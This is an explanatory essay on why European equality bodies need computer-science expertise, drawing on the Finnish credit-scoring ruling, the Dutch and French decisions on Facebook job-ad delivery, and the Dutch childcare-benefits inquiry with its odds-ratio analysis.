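# Why equality bodies need computer-science expertise to oversee discriminatory automated decisions

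## What equality bodies do, and why they were advised to hire computer scientists

An equality body is a public institution with a legal mandate to promote equal treatment and help people who suffer discrimination. It is supposed to be independent of the government that funds it, and its help is free. All 27 members of the European Union have at least one, as do Norway, Serbia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and several other countries. Most equality bodies belong to Equinet, a network whose brochure *National Equality Bodies* (2024) lists 47 members. Some countries divide the work among several bodies. Belgium has an institute for equality between women and men and another body, Unia, for most other grounds of discrimination, while Croatia has three ombuds offices. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission does comparable work on employment discrimination.

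In *The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination*, Capellà Ricart traces the European obligation to have equality bodies back to Directive 2000/43/EC, which required every member state to designate a body for equal treatment regardless of racial or ethnic origin. Later directives extended this requirement to equal treatment regardless of sex, and many countries voluntarily went further. The early directives contained very little about the bodies' powers, money or staff. The EU tried to fix this in 2024 with its two Standards Directives.

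Equality bodies differ considerably in what they can do with a complaint. Equinet (2018) separates promotion-type functions from tribunal-type ones, but there are also differences within each type. Advisers, such as Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, tell people where they stand in law and try to settle disputes. Litigators, such as Unia, can also go to court. Bulgaria's Commission for Protection against Discrimination works more like a tribunal, hearing both sides and issuing a binding decision. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also hears both sides, but its rulings are not binding. The types overlap, since the Dutch institute is also the country's human rights institution, as is Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which can litigate too.

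They also need different kinds of technical help. An adviser has to guess whether a suspicion about software is worth pursuing, while a litigator needs figures that can withstand a challenge from the other side's expert. A tribunal has to judge the parties' calculations, even if it never does any of its own.

A complaint usually begins with a call, a letter or a web form. Staff check whether it falls within the equality body's mandate, which depends on both the ground of discrimination and the area of life. Equinet notes that in some countries, religious discrimination in housing or education may fall outside the mandate. If the complaint passes, staff collect documents from the complainant and question the accused organisation, though their power to require answers varies. They may then offer conciliation or mediation. If that fails, the complaint ends in an opinion, a binding decision or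 a court case, depending on the body's powers.

Some equality bodies can also open an own-initiative inquiry, without waiting for a complaint. This power is especially useful against automated decision systems, because few people complain about treatment they cannot see. These systems are software, from a fixed rule to a machine-learning model, that makes or shapes decisions about people. Equality bodies often cannot see the treatment either. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) describes how hard they find it to learn even which public authorities use such systems.

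### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and the burden of proof

European law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that, intentionally or not, puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

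Victims rarely hold the evidence, so the EU's equality directives divide the burden of proof. The complainant must first establish facts from which a court or other competent authority may presume that discrimination took place. The accused organisation then loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate. In cases of indirect discrimination, the complainant's facts are often statistics. The European Court of Human Rights accepted such statistics in 2007 in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, a case about Roma children in special schools.

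A hypothetical parcel company buys software that scores job applications, and it interviews the applicants with the highest scores. The software never receives an applicant's sex, but it deducts points for any break in employment longer than a year. The company interviews 250 of the 500 men who apply and 150 of the 500 women. Deducting points for being a woman would be direct discrimination. The rule about breaks applies equally to men and women, but it disadvantages people who have stopped work to care for children or parents, most of whom are women. It is therefore indirect discrimination unless the company can justify it.

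The woman who complains knows none of this and has only a rejection email. If the equality body obtains the two interview rates, 50 per cent and 30 per cent, it can argue for a presumption of discrimination. The company must then show that the rule serves a real purpose, such as finding drivers who stay, and that no milder rule would achieve it.

The technical work in such a case is modest, but the equality body needs someone who can do it. That person must request the applications, scores and outcomes, and check that the company has sent them rather than a product brochure. They must also judge whether chance could explain the difference, which is not realistic with a thousand applicants. If there were only ten men and ten women, five interviews against three would give the same percentages but prove almost nothing. They must also examine the supplier's test if the company replies that it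 showed people with breaks leave sooner.

### How software discriminates without anyone intending it

A person wrote the offending rule at the parcel company, but with machine learning nobody has to write one. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and a program searches them for details that tend to accompany the outcome. The result, called a model, scores new cases by those details. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, explains how this can lead to discrimination. Its account follows the American researchers Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst.

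Sometimes the past decisions were already unfair. In the 1980s a British medical school developed a program to sort its applications and trained it on admission files from earlier years. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background because the people who selected students in those years had disadvantaged them too. Amazon reportedly found that a tool for screening job applicants favoured men for much the same reason, and abandoned it.

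Training data can also mislead by leaving people out. Boston used an app, Street Bump, to collect reports of damaged roads from drivers' smartphones. If poorer residents own fewer smartphones, their streets generate fewer reports and may get fewer repairs, even though nobody made a decision about poor people. Police records can instead overrepresent a neighbourhood. If officers patrol it more heavily than others, they record more crime there, and a model trained on those records will direct them back to it.

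A badly chosen target is harder to spot, because it looks like an ordinary management decision. An employer who wants software to find "good" employees must first define "good", for example as making many sales or never arriving late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, they will be late more often through no fault of their own. Software that predicts punctuality will then give them lower scores, even if they outperform their colleagues at everything else. This can happen even when the data are complete and accurate and the model predicts lateness very well.

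Automated decisions can also discriminate through proxies, which are pieces of information that stand in for a protected characteristic. A bank that deletes ethnic origin from its records can still discriminate if it keeps postcodes that correlate with ethnicity. Deleting the postcodes may not help much, because other data can also act as proxies. For example, a 2009 study cited by Zuiderveen Borgesius found that lists of Facebook friends revealed which users were gay. Removing everything that correlates with ethnicity would also remove some information that helps predict who repays loans. Barocas and Selbst conclude that removing the disadvantage entirely means accepting less accurate predictions. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* (2026) expressly states that discrimination can occur by proxy.

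An organisation could choose a proxy on purpose, and an investigator would find that harder to detect than open discrimination. But much of the problem involves no sophisticated technology. For this reason, Xenidis covers fixed-rule systems as well as machine learning, and observes that European public authorities seem to use fixed-rule systems more widely. The kind of system in use affects how much an investigator needs to know.

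### The advice in the 2018 study

Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor who works in a computing institute at Radboud University in the Netherlands, calls the study a "quick scan". It reviews the literature and includes no fieldwork among equality bodies. Its advice on technical staff is one paragraph long.

Equality bodies were advised to teach their staff the basics of AI and to involve computer scientists, who can recognise and understand certain risks better than lawyers can. Computer scientists who are not AI specialists can still carry out some investigations, and they often know which specialist to hire when one is needed. An equality body can hire computer scientists for a single project or more permanently, depending on its budget. "Computer scientist" here means anyone with enough knowledge of AI, including data scientists, so "technical staff" is a better term.

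The comparison with lawyers has little support, just one footnote citing research on data protection authorities. Zuiderveen Borgesius supports it better, though not quite deliberately, in the study's discussion of COMPAS, software that courts in parts of the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. The supplier, Northpointe, denied that the software was unfair. The two sides mostly disagreed about which standard of fairness to apply.

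One plausible standard of equal treatment compares error rates between groups, as ProPublica did. Another is calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same chance of reoffending in every group. Statisticians have shown that a calibrated score cannot also produce equal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

For example, suppose a score has two levels, high and low. It is calibrated because, in both groups, 60 per cent of people with a high score reoffend and 20 per cent of people with a low score do. Group A has 500 people at each level. 600 of them do not reoffend, and 200 of those 600 had a high score, or one in three. Group B has 200 people with a high score and 800 with a low one. 720 of them do not reoffend, and 80 of those 720 had a high score, or one in nine. People who do not reoffend are therefore three times as likely to have a high score in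 group A as in group B, even though the score is calibrated.

If a supplier says its product is "equally accurate for all groups", a statistician would immediately ask which kind of accuracy the supplier measured, but a lawyer has no obvious reason to ask. Zuiderveen Borgesius had help on this point. In a footnote, he credits most of the paragraph on the dispute to Michael Veale, who studies machine learning in government.

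The study is less clear about how much expertise an equality body needs. Zuiderveen Borgesius later warns that overseeing and auditing AI systems takes "considerable expertise", which seems to conflict with the earlier reassurance about non-specialists. They could both be true if the reassurance is about noticing a problem and the warning is about a full audit, but the study does not make this distinction.

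Equality bodies could also get technical help without recruiting staff. According to the study, many data protection authorities already have technical experts, and some have hired outsiders. For example, researchers from the University of Leuven examined Facebook's tracking of users for the Belgian authority. The study adds that academics are often glad to help regulators but lack regular contact with them.

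### The evidence that simple scrutiny works

The reassurance about non-specialists relies on a quotation from Rieke, Bogen and Robinson's *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*: "Scrutiny doesn't have to be sophisticated to be successful." Upturn, an American research group, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, published the report in 2018.

They reviewed research in computer science and social science, held dozens of interviews and conversations with digital rights advocates, regulators, technologists and industry representatives, and collected real attempts to examine automated systems. Their appendix lists 21 such attempts. In 17 of them, investigators studied the system's inputs and outputs. Only five involved source code, the text of the program itself.

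Some of the work they describe was simple. The Consumer Federation of America asked major insurers for quotes using one test profile, changing only marital status, and found that single, separated, widowed and divorced customers would pay more than married ones. A lawyer with enough patience could run the same test. In Poland, a civil society group studied how unemployed people were profiled by reading the list of questions they were asked and collecting statistics on who was placed in each category. Women, older people and the less educated were more likely to be classed as "far" from the labour market, which gave them lower priority for services.

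Even an investigator who doesn't examine the source code may need a good statistician, because inputs and outputs can be hard to study. The US Federal Reserve Board analysed more than 300,000 credit records, to which it had added demographic data, to test whether credit scores worked as a stand-in for race. It concluded that they did not. ProPublica's work on COMPAS required freedom-of-information requests, manual reconstruction of criminal records and statistical modelling.

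A more serious difficulty in applying the remark to equality bodies is that none of the 21 investigations was carried out by one. Academics, journalists and campaigners did most of them, and by success Rieke and colleagues largely meant public attention. They also drew on notable examples, which reveal little about how often simple scrutiny found nothing. A newspaper can publish a suspicious pattern and leave the company to respond, but an equality body has to establish a presumption of discrimination and then answer the rebuttal that the rule on the burden of proof practically guarantees. Rieke and colleagues were aware of this difference and wrote that more advanced methods seem most useful where an investigator needs more detail or certainty, for instance to guide regulators or to forestall rebuttals.

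Their conclusion also fits poorly with the advice to hire computer scientists, because they found bigger obstacles to scrutiny than a lack of technical expertise. Too often the public did not know that a system existed, what it was for or which data it used. For an equality body, that would make the legal power to obtain records a higher priority than hiring someone to analyse them.

### Three separate claims

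The case for computer scientists in equality bodies contains three claims, and a person could accept any one of them while doubting the rest.

The most basic claim is that equality bodies need technical knowledge because they meet cases they cannot resolve, or would get wrong, without someone who can examine data or software. An investigation that stalled until a statistician joined would support this claim, while one resolved by a leaked memo or a candid interview would count against it, however complicated the software. Even an expert cannot analyse records that the equality body never receives. The Council of Europe now recommends that governments consider giving equality bodies the right to obtain information about AI systems and to test them. Where governments do so, equality bodies are likely to lack people who can use the records, rather than the records themselves.

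A different claim is that general knowledge is often enough, meaning that the work can usually be done by someone who can clean a dataset, compare two rates and allow for chance, without experience of machine-learning models. Individual cases can prove that this is sometimes true, but proving that it is often true would require counting all the relevant cases, including those that equality bodies dropped or never recognised as being about software.

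The claim that equality bodies should have some of this knowledge in-house is about organisation and money. It goes further than Zuiderveen Borgesius did in 2018, who let the choice between a project and a permanent post depend on the budget. It also does not follow from the other two claims. An equality body might badly need a statistician, but need only an ordinary one and manage well with a university contract.

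The best argument for employing a computer scientist is that computer scientists know which specialist to hire. Choosing an expert, asking the right question and telling a good answer from a poor one all take some knowledge of the subject, and a body that buys in all its expertise has nobody who can judge the advice it gets. It may not even look for an expert if no one at intake realises that a rejection email came from a scoring program. The argument against is that there may be too little work. A small equality body that sees two such cases a year would be paying a full salary for a few weeks of work, unless the same person also handled the equality data that many of these institutions already collect.

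## Finnish credit scoring and Facebook job advertisements: judging a system by its inputs and outputs

In two of the best-known European disputes over automated decisions, the authorities reached a ruling without examining the software itself. In Finland, they read a list of the facts used to calculate a credit score. The Dutch and French equality bodies relied on campaigners' count of which Facebook users saw which job advertisements.

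### The Finnish credit score

In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials on credit from an online shop. He spoke Finnish and lived in a thinly populated rural area. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down, and he asked why. The fullest account of what followed is *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a German group that monitors automated decisions.

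Svea Ekonomi first told him that it did not have to give a reason. It then said that a scoring service had rated him by statistical methods, that such services do not consider the individual applicant's creditworthiness, and that this might seem unfair. The man went to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigates complaints and can ask a separate tribunal to prohibit a practice. The Ombudsman's office investigated for more than a year, failed to reconcile the two sides, and then took the case to the tribunal.

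The office learned that Svea Ekonomi had consulted a register of payment defaults, a credit score and its own records. The man had no defaults in the register or the company's records, so only the score counted against him. AlgorithmWatch says the score came from an outside supplier, while *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) describes it as the company's own.

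The system used a crude method, converting the percentage of people with bad credit records in each group into points. Men default more often than women, so they received fewer points. Finnish speakers received fewer than speakers of Swedish, the country's other official language, and Sargeant and Magnusson add that ethnic minorities with a different first language were also at a disadvantage. The man's age and rural address also counted against him. Nobody had asked about his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

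Svea Ekonomi's defence was legal and commercial rather than technical. It argued that different treatment is lawful if it is based on legislation, has an acceptable objective and uses proportionate means. It also gave economic reasons, according to a statement by the Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, published by Equinet. The company had a practical point, since a lender offering credit at an online checkout can hardly carry out a detailed background check. Its country manager, Pasi Väre, told the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset that an address was only one element in an overall assessment of the individual, that other lenders used similar scores, and that no outsider should set the company's criteria. His claim about individual assessment is hard to reconcile with what the company had told the applicant.

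The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi on 21 March 2018, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The tribunal accepted that lending is a business and that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. But it held that creditworthiness means the applicant's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets, and that a lender may not base its decision solely on how other people behave.

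The tribunal then considered each characteristic separately. EU law already prohibited the use of gender as an actuarial factor in financial services. Scoring by first language in practice meant sorting people by ethnicity. The company had offered no evidence that general data about an area indicate whether a particular resident can repay a loan. The tribunal thought age might be relevant when a lender assesses young people, but it did not accept the way this lender had used it.

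Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) describes the finding as direct multiple discrimination. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the company did not change its policy within six months. Svea Ekonomi announced an appeal but never filed one, so the decision is final.

### Why a list of inputs was enough

An investigator who has the list of factors and their points can check a points system of this kind by hand, without an experiment or access to the program. In an invented example, the pass mark is 85, and an applicant gets 20 points for age and 15 for address. Men get 22 points and women 30, while Finnish speakers get 24 and Swedish speakers 30. A Finnish-speaking man scores 81 and fails. With the same age and address, a Finnish-speaking woman scores 89 and a Swedish-speaking man scores 87, so both pass.

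The law made the Ombudsman's job even easier. Using a protected characteristic against someone is enough to establish direct discrimination, so the Ombudsman did not have to compare the results of thousands of applicants. The fact that men default more often did not help the lender either. The tribunal objected that the prediction concerned other people, and a statistical analysis of how well the score predicted defaults would not have answered that objection.

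Sargeant and Magnusson restate the case in mathematical terms, though the tribunal needed little of this. A lender wants to know p(y | x), the probability of an outcome y, such as a default, for a person with features x. Svea Ekonomi's score came closer to p(y | x_p), where x_p includes only protected characteristics. Sargeant and Magnusson conclude that the score failed their test of "conditional estimation parity", under which a model's errors should not differ between groups of people who are alike in legitimate features such as income. Their evidence is that the score still ranked Finnish and Swedish speakers differently when the other variables were the same. This establishes unequal scores but not unequal errors. To measure errors, an investigator would need records of who later repaid, and the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on such records.

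So the Ombudsman's office needed the authority to get the list, enough numeracy to follow how percentages became points, and the sense to notice that income was missing. A lawyer who can use a spreadsheet has enough technical skill for this.

Other cases have been as simple. Equinet (2020) describes a British chain of gyms whose computer used members' titles to decide which changing room they could enter. It treated "Doctor" as a male title, so a woman with a medical degree could not open the women's changing room with her card. The gym admitted the mistake without litigation. In another country, an equality ombudsman investigated how a state-owned bank's algorithm had calculated the credit risk of a person over 60, and the bank changed its rules.

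Checking a system's list of inputs reveals less about discrimination once an organisation has removed the obvious ones. Suppose Svea Ekonomi had deleted gender and language but kept the address. Swedish speakers in Finland live mostly along the coast, so the address would have become a proxy for language. Before the ruling, the Ombudsman warned, as MTV Uutiset reported, that treating people differently by address could allow indirect discrimination by ethnic origin. Proving such discrimination would have required data on addresses, scores and languages, and someone able to analyse it. With a machine-learning model that uses several hundred inputs, the list alone might reveal very little.

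At the time of the ruling, Pimiä said that other lenders seemed to score people in a similar way, and planned to examine them. Eight years later, *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) from Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reported that some credit institutions had still not assessed whether their scoring criteria were lawful under equality legislation. Those assessments would also start with reading a list of criteria, so a shortage of machine-learning experts can hardly be the obstacle.

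### Facebook's job advertisements

Unlike the Finnish applicant, who knew he had been refused credit, a woman who never sees a Facebook advertisement for a mechanic's job doesn't know that she missed it.

Advertisers on Facebook choose an audience, but Meta, which owns Facebook, uses an algorithm that learns from users' clicks to select who within that audience sees the advertisement. Suppose an advertisement for a mechanic first goes to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 20 of the men and 10 of the women click on it. A system built to maximise clicks will then favour men for the rest of the budget. A two-to-one difference in interest can become a far larger difference in who learns of the job, and most of the women who would have clicked never see the advertisement.

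Global Witness, a research and campaign organisation based in England, tested this in 2022 and 2023 by placing advertisements for real jobs. It ran the tests in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA, an American television station. Such a test needs no privileged access, because the tester buys an advertisement, sets no limit by sex, and reads the audience figures that the platform gives its customers.

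According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men saw 90.9 per cent of the advertisements for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6 per cent of those for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher. These figures pool several countries and jobs. A statistician would want separate Dutch and French results for each job, and the number of advertisements behind each percentage. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the percentages count viewers or advertisements seen mostly by one sex.

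Even so, the design was good because it compared jobs with each other. If more men than women used Facebook, men would be overrepresented among the viewers of every advertisement. If rival advertisers paid more to reach women, every job advertisement would reach fewer women. Neither explains a gap that reverses when the job changes from mechanic to preschool teacher.

The tests led to four complaints by Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, and the French Fondation des Femmes. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in Opinion 2025-17 that Meta Platforms Ireland had indirectly discriminated by sex when showing job advertisements to Dutch users. Prakken d'Oliveira, a Dutch law firm, notes that the Institute applied national equal treatment legislation, including the General Equal Treatment Act, which is based on European law.

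The Institute started with the algorithm's results. CNN's Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reported that women in the Netherlands mostly saw ads for "typically female professions". The algorithm learns from clicks, so without monitoring it can form a biased picture of users and reinforce stereotypes. The Institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm but did not refute the suggestion that this could promote stereotyping, so it failed to rebut the presumption of discrimination.

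The burden of proof saved the Institute much technical work because Meta, the only party that could see inside the system, had to do the explaining. This worked because Meta's answer was weak. If Meta had submitted a long statistical study showing that users' own choices produced the whole gap, someone at the Institute would have had to judge it.

Meta had made a different argument when commenting on an earlier American case. It said that it restricts how advertisers can target job, housing and credit advertisements and does not let them choose an audience by gender. That may be true, but it does not answer Global Witness's complaint, which concerned what Facebook does after the advertiser has chosen an audience. A lawyer who did not know that these were two separate steps might well have accepted Meta's reply.

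The French Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness, Fondation des Femmes and the women engineers' organisation Femmes Ingénieures. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the decision as finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". The decision called this indirect discrimination. According to the agency text on LexisNexis, a legal database, the Defender recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make the display of job advertisements non-discriminatory, and gave them three months to report on their measures.

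Meta rejected the French decision on 4 November and said it was "assessing our options" (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The Dutch opinion is not binding, although CNN reported that Facebook "must" revise its algorithm. Even so, the Dutch interior minister told parliament in a letter that over three quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination lead to measures (Rijkaart, *Reactie op evaluaties College voor de Rechten van de Mens*, 2025). Most of those findings presumably concern Dutch employers, schools and shops, which have more reason to care about the Institute's opinion than a company with a worldwide advertising system does.

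Facebook has had to change such a system before. According to MediaLaws, the US Justice Department sued the company over discrimination in housing advertisements, and the settlement required Facebook to develop a new system to address discrimination in their delivery. But that agreement ended a lawsuit, whereas the French Defender had only made a recommendation.

### What the test could not establish

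Global Witness showed that a gap existed but could not show what caused it. The algorithm might use a person's sex directly, use interests that differ between men and women, or react to the picture in the advertisement. Meta's admission about gender data makes the first explanation more plausible, but it does not show how much weight the algorithm gives that data.

The cause makes a legal difference. If Facebook shows a woman fewer mechanic's jobs because it has recorded that she is a woman, that looks like direct discrimination, which European law would generally not allow Meta to justify. If it does so because she has never clicked on anything about cars, the discrimination is indirect and Meta may try to justify it. The French wording, that users are treated differently because of their gender, reads like direct discrimination, yet the Defender classified it as indirect. The complainants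 would have won either way, but in a case where the company had a good justification, complainants could lose because the cause was unknown.

An equality body that knows only a system's results can tell a company to stop producing discriminatory ones, but it can't say which part of the system to change. It can at least check whether the company has complied by having someone run the advertisements again.

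Outside testing of this kind depends on the company continuing to allow it. Global Witness could do its test only because Facebook sells advertisements to almost anyone and tells customers who saw them. Meta could close a tester's account, refuse the advertisements or leave sex out of its audience figures. Outsiders with more standing than a campaign group have struggled too. An assessment of Dutch government Facebook pages, published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's portal for official documents, concluded that the pages might greatly affect human rights. The assessors could not determine the actual effects because they lacked meaningful access to Facebook's data processing.

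Test results can also be out of date by the time of a ruling. The advertisements ran in 2022 and 2023, and the rulings came in 2025. A company can change its algorithm several times in two years and then argue that the tests describe a system it no longer uses. Only a new test could rebut that argument, and the complainants may have no money left for one.

### Could the equality bodies have acted without the campaigners?

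The Finnish case needed one persistent applicant and no campaign group, whereas the Facebook cases would probably not have happened without Global Witness. When Equinet surveyed its members in 2019, the 30 organisations that replied rarely received complaints from the public about algorithms. Most seemed unsure how such systems were being used in their countries, and many worried that they lacked the technical expertise to deal with them. Those that had acted seemed to have done so because somebody brought them a problem.

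The French Defender was already ahead of most equality bodies on algorithmic discrimination. By 2019 it had started a formal project on the subject and had published decisions on scoring by banks and insurers and on Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions. Even so, it received the Facebook case as a complaint with the test results attached.

An equality body would mainly have needed someone who knew that Facebook makes its own choice of viewers after the advertiser has chosen an audience, and who thought of testing it. A few advertisements cost little, and counting the men and women who saw them is easy. The Dutch Institute has had staff who can do much harder calculations. Equinet's *Handbook on Identifying and Using Equality Data in Legal Casework* (2024) describes the Institute's investigation of pay in Dutch hospitals, for which it gathered the figures and ran its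 own statistical test. The Facebook case therefore suggests that equality bodies need technical staff more to work out what to test than to do the calculations.

Some equality bodies would have had legal reasons to hesitate. A company might object if the Dutch Institute ran a test and then ruled on the result. Equinet acknowledges that this could look like a lack of impartiality, but reports that nobody had challenged the Serbian equality body, which regularly uses its own research in its decisions. The difficulty is greater in Belgium, and having a technician on staff would not solve it. Unia can use evidence of a pattern to shift the burden of proof, but according to Equinet, the courts would not regard such evidence as legitimate if someone had gathered it proactively to uncover discrimination for a lawsuit.

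Instead of testing the system, a lawyer might rely on its secrecy. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer whose pay system nobody could understand might have to prove that it did not discriminate, and Equinet sees no reason not to extend this principle to AI. In *Danfoss*, however, the employees' union also had figures showing that women earned less on average. A lawyer who used this argument against Facebook would probably still need someone to count who saw the advertisements.

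## Dutch childcare benefits: a statistical inquiry into a tax authority

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed the records of everyone who received childcare allowance in 2014 and 2018 to find out whether the Dutch tax authority had checked parents of foreign origin more often than other parents. The Institute produced these figures itself, whereas in the later and much smaller case against Facebook it used figures supplied by campaigners.

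The Dutch childcare allowance covers part of the cost of a nursery or registered childminder for parents who work or study. A department of the tax authority pays it in advance, based on information from the parents, and settles the final amount later. Parents who have received too much must repay the excess. For years the authority demanded the whole sum back even when the mistake was small. According to an English account published by Equinet, a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned.

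The parliamentary inquiry did not establish whether this treatment affected everyone equally. The Dutch data protection authority had found signs that it did not: a self-learning risk model used foreign nationality as a risk factor, and officials had asked for nationality data in fraud investigations. From December 2020, several dozen parents complained to the Institute that the tax authority had discriminated against them because of their origin, but none of them could know how it had treated anyone else.

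In spring 2021 the Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) decided to demand the authority's records and look for a pattern relevant to all the complaints. Equinet calls this an own-initiative investigation, although complaints prompted it. The Institute published the results in September 2022 in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022).

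### Choosing the groups and getting the records

According to the EU's Court of Justice, the best way to show indirect discrimination with statistics is to take everyone subject to a rule and compare the percentage it affects in each group. The Institute therefore asked for records on all 527,838 people who received the allowance in 2014 and all 664,036 who received it in 2018. The year 2014 came up often in the complaints and in earlier reports. The Institute added 2018 as a control year because it was the last full year before the highest administrative court restrained the authority's demands for repayment.

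The Institute built its two groups from nationality and registration data. It counted people as of foreign origin if they had only a foreign nationality, had a second nationality besides the Dutch one, or had immigrated since 1989, even if they were now Dutch. Everyone else counted as of Dutch origin. These categories are crude, because a woman born in Rotterdam to Turkish parents, with only a Dutch passport, would have been in the Dutch group. If officials also checked people like her more often, the comparison understated the real gap.

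The data protection authority had found that the tax authority unlawfully recorded the second nationalities used in the inquiry. An organisation that obeys the rules may have much less data for an equality body to analyse. Weerts (2026) interviewed 14 data professionals in and around the Dutch public sector for *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study of statistical methods that the Institute commissioned from Eindhoven University of Technology. Some had no suitable data on protected characteristics, or had waited years to learn whether they could use what they had.

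The groups also raised a legal problem that statistics could not resolve. Dutch equality law prohibits discrimination in social security only on the ground of race, but the data protection authority had found discrimination by nationality. The Court of Justice had held in two cases that treating citizens of the EU and its close neighbours differently from everyone else was not ethnic discrimination. The Institute replied that those cases compared different groups. It relied instead on *Biao v. Denmark*, in which the European Court of Human Rights had treated a rule favouring people of Danish origin as ethnic discrimination.

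For each parent, the Institute wanted to know whether the authority had applied any of six measures. Four were checks:

- The risk model scored applications and changes to them, and sent those with high scores to an official.
- A simple rule called "high allowance, high risk" picked out large payments.
- A team known as CAF investigated suspected organised fraud, especially around childminding agencies.
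- Officials also made enquiries when they settled the final amount.

The other two measures were a label for parents and a register of fraud signals. Parents labelled as having acted with "intent or gross negligence" could not get a repayment plan adjusted to their means. For years the authority applied this label automatically to debts above a certain amount, and a later sample suggested that it was wrong in 94 per cent of cases. The register, FSV, covered almost 250,000 people.

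Getting the first set of data took about five months. The Institute's team first had to meet policy staff and data analysts at the authority to learn how the checks worked and which records existed. The authority's data department then assembled the records to the team's specification. A different department held the label and the register, and a second request took about as long as the first. The last data arrived in February 2022.

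Data protection rules required the records to stay in the authority's systems, so the team worked on site, using laptops and software the authority lent them. This protected parents' privacy but made the Institute dependent on the organisation it was investigating. The authority cooperated, but a less willing one could have delayed the work much longer.

Some of the data needed cleaning. Officials had recorded the label of intent or gross negligence only in free-text notes, each in their own way, so a search could miss some parents and wrongly include others. The team also reduced the number of checks on each person to a yes or a no, so a parent checked five times counted the same as one checked once.

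### From four numbers to an odds ratio

The team arranged the data for each measure in a contingency table, with one row per group and one column per outcome. The Institute explained its method with figures from a Spanish case, C-389/20, which the Court of Justice had decided in February 2022. Domestic workers in Spain belonged to a special social security scheme that gave them no unemployment insurance.

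| | Domestic workers' scheme | General scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17,171 | 8,101,899 |
| Women | 366,991 | 7,770,798 |

A chi-square test shows whether chance could plausibly explain such a table. About 2.4 per cent of all these workers belonged to the domestic workers' scheme. If sex made no difference, one would expect the same share of the women to belong to it, or about 192,300, but there were 366,991. For each of the four cells, the test squares the gap between the actual and expected numbers and divides the result by the expected number. It then adds up the four results, which here total about 325,434. For a table with two rows and two columns, statisticians usually call anything above 3.84 significant.

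The Institute also calculated an odds ratio to measure the size of the difference, which the test does not do. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who experience it divided by the number who do not. For women, the odds of being in the domestic workers' scheme are 366,991 divided by 7,770,798, or 0.0472. For men they are 17,171 divided by 8,101,899, or 0.0021. Dividing the women's odds by the men's gives an odds ratio of about 22.

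The odds ratio is useful in practice because it is the same whether one compares women with men or one scheme with the other. The Court had compared the schemes, noting that women made up about 95 per cent of one and 49 per cent of the other.

### What the Institute found

In both years, the authority applied every measure more often to people of foreign origin. The table shows the percentage of each group affected and the odds ratio. The odds ratios for checks on the final amount are calculated from the published percentages, and the rest are the Institute's own figures.

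| Measure | Dutch origin, 2014 | Foreign origin, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2014 | Dutch origin, 2018 | Foreign origin, 2018 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.39 | 0.16% | 0.91% | 5.74 |
| High allowance, high risk | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.60 | 0.61% | 2.13% | 3.52 |
| CAF | 0.07% | 1.05% | 16.10 | none | none | none |
| Checks on the final amount | 10.37% | 16.56% | 1.72 | 17.82% | 21.17% | 1.24 |
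| Any of these checks | 11.03% | 21.38% | 2.19 | 18.33% | 23.02% | 1.33 |
| Intent or gross negligence | 0.48% | 3.25% | 6.99 | 0.05% | 0.27% | 5.08 |
| Fraud register | 1.59% | 7.82% | 5.25 | 1.27% | 4.77% | 3.90 |

To presume indirect discrimination, the Institute needed to show that the authority's methods affected a considerably greater percentage of one group. The Court of Justice has said little about what "considerably" means. The Institute applied the lowest odds ratio among the checks with large gaps, 3.52, to a hypothetical population with equal numbers of both groups. In that population, 78 per cent of the people selected (3.52 divided by 4.52) would be of foreign origin and 22 per cent of Dutch origin. The Institute judged the shift from an even split to 78 and 22 considerable. The label and the register had higher odds ratios, so they met the standard too.

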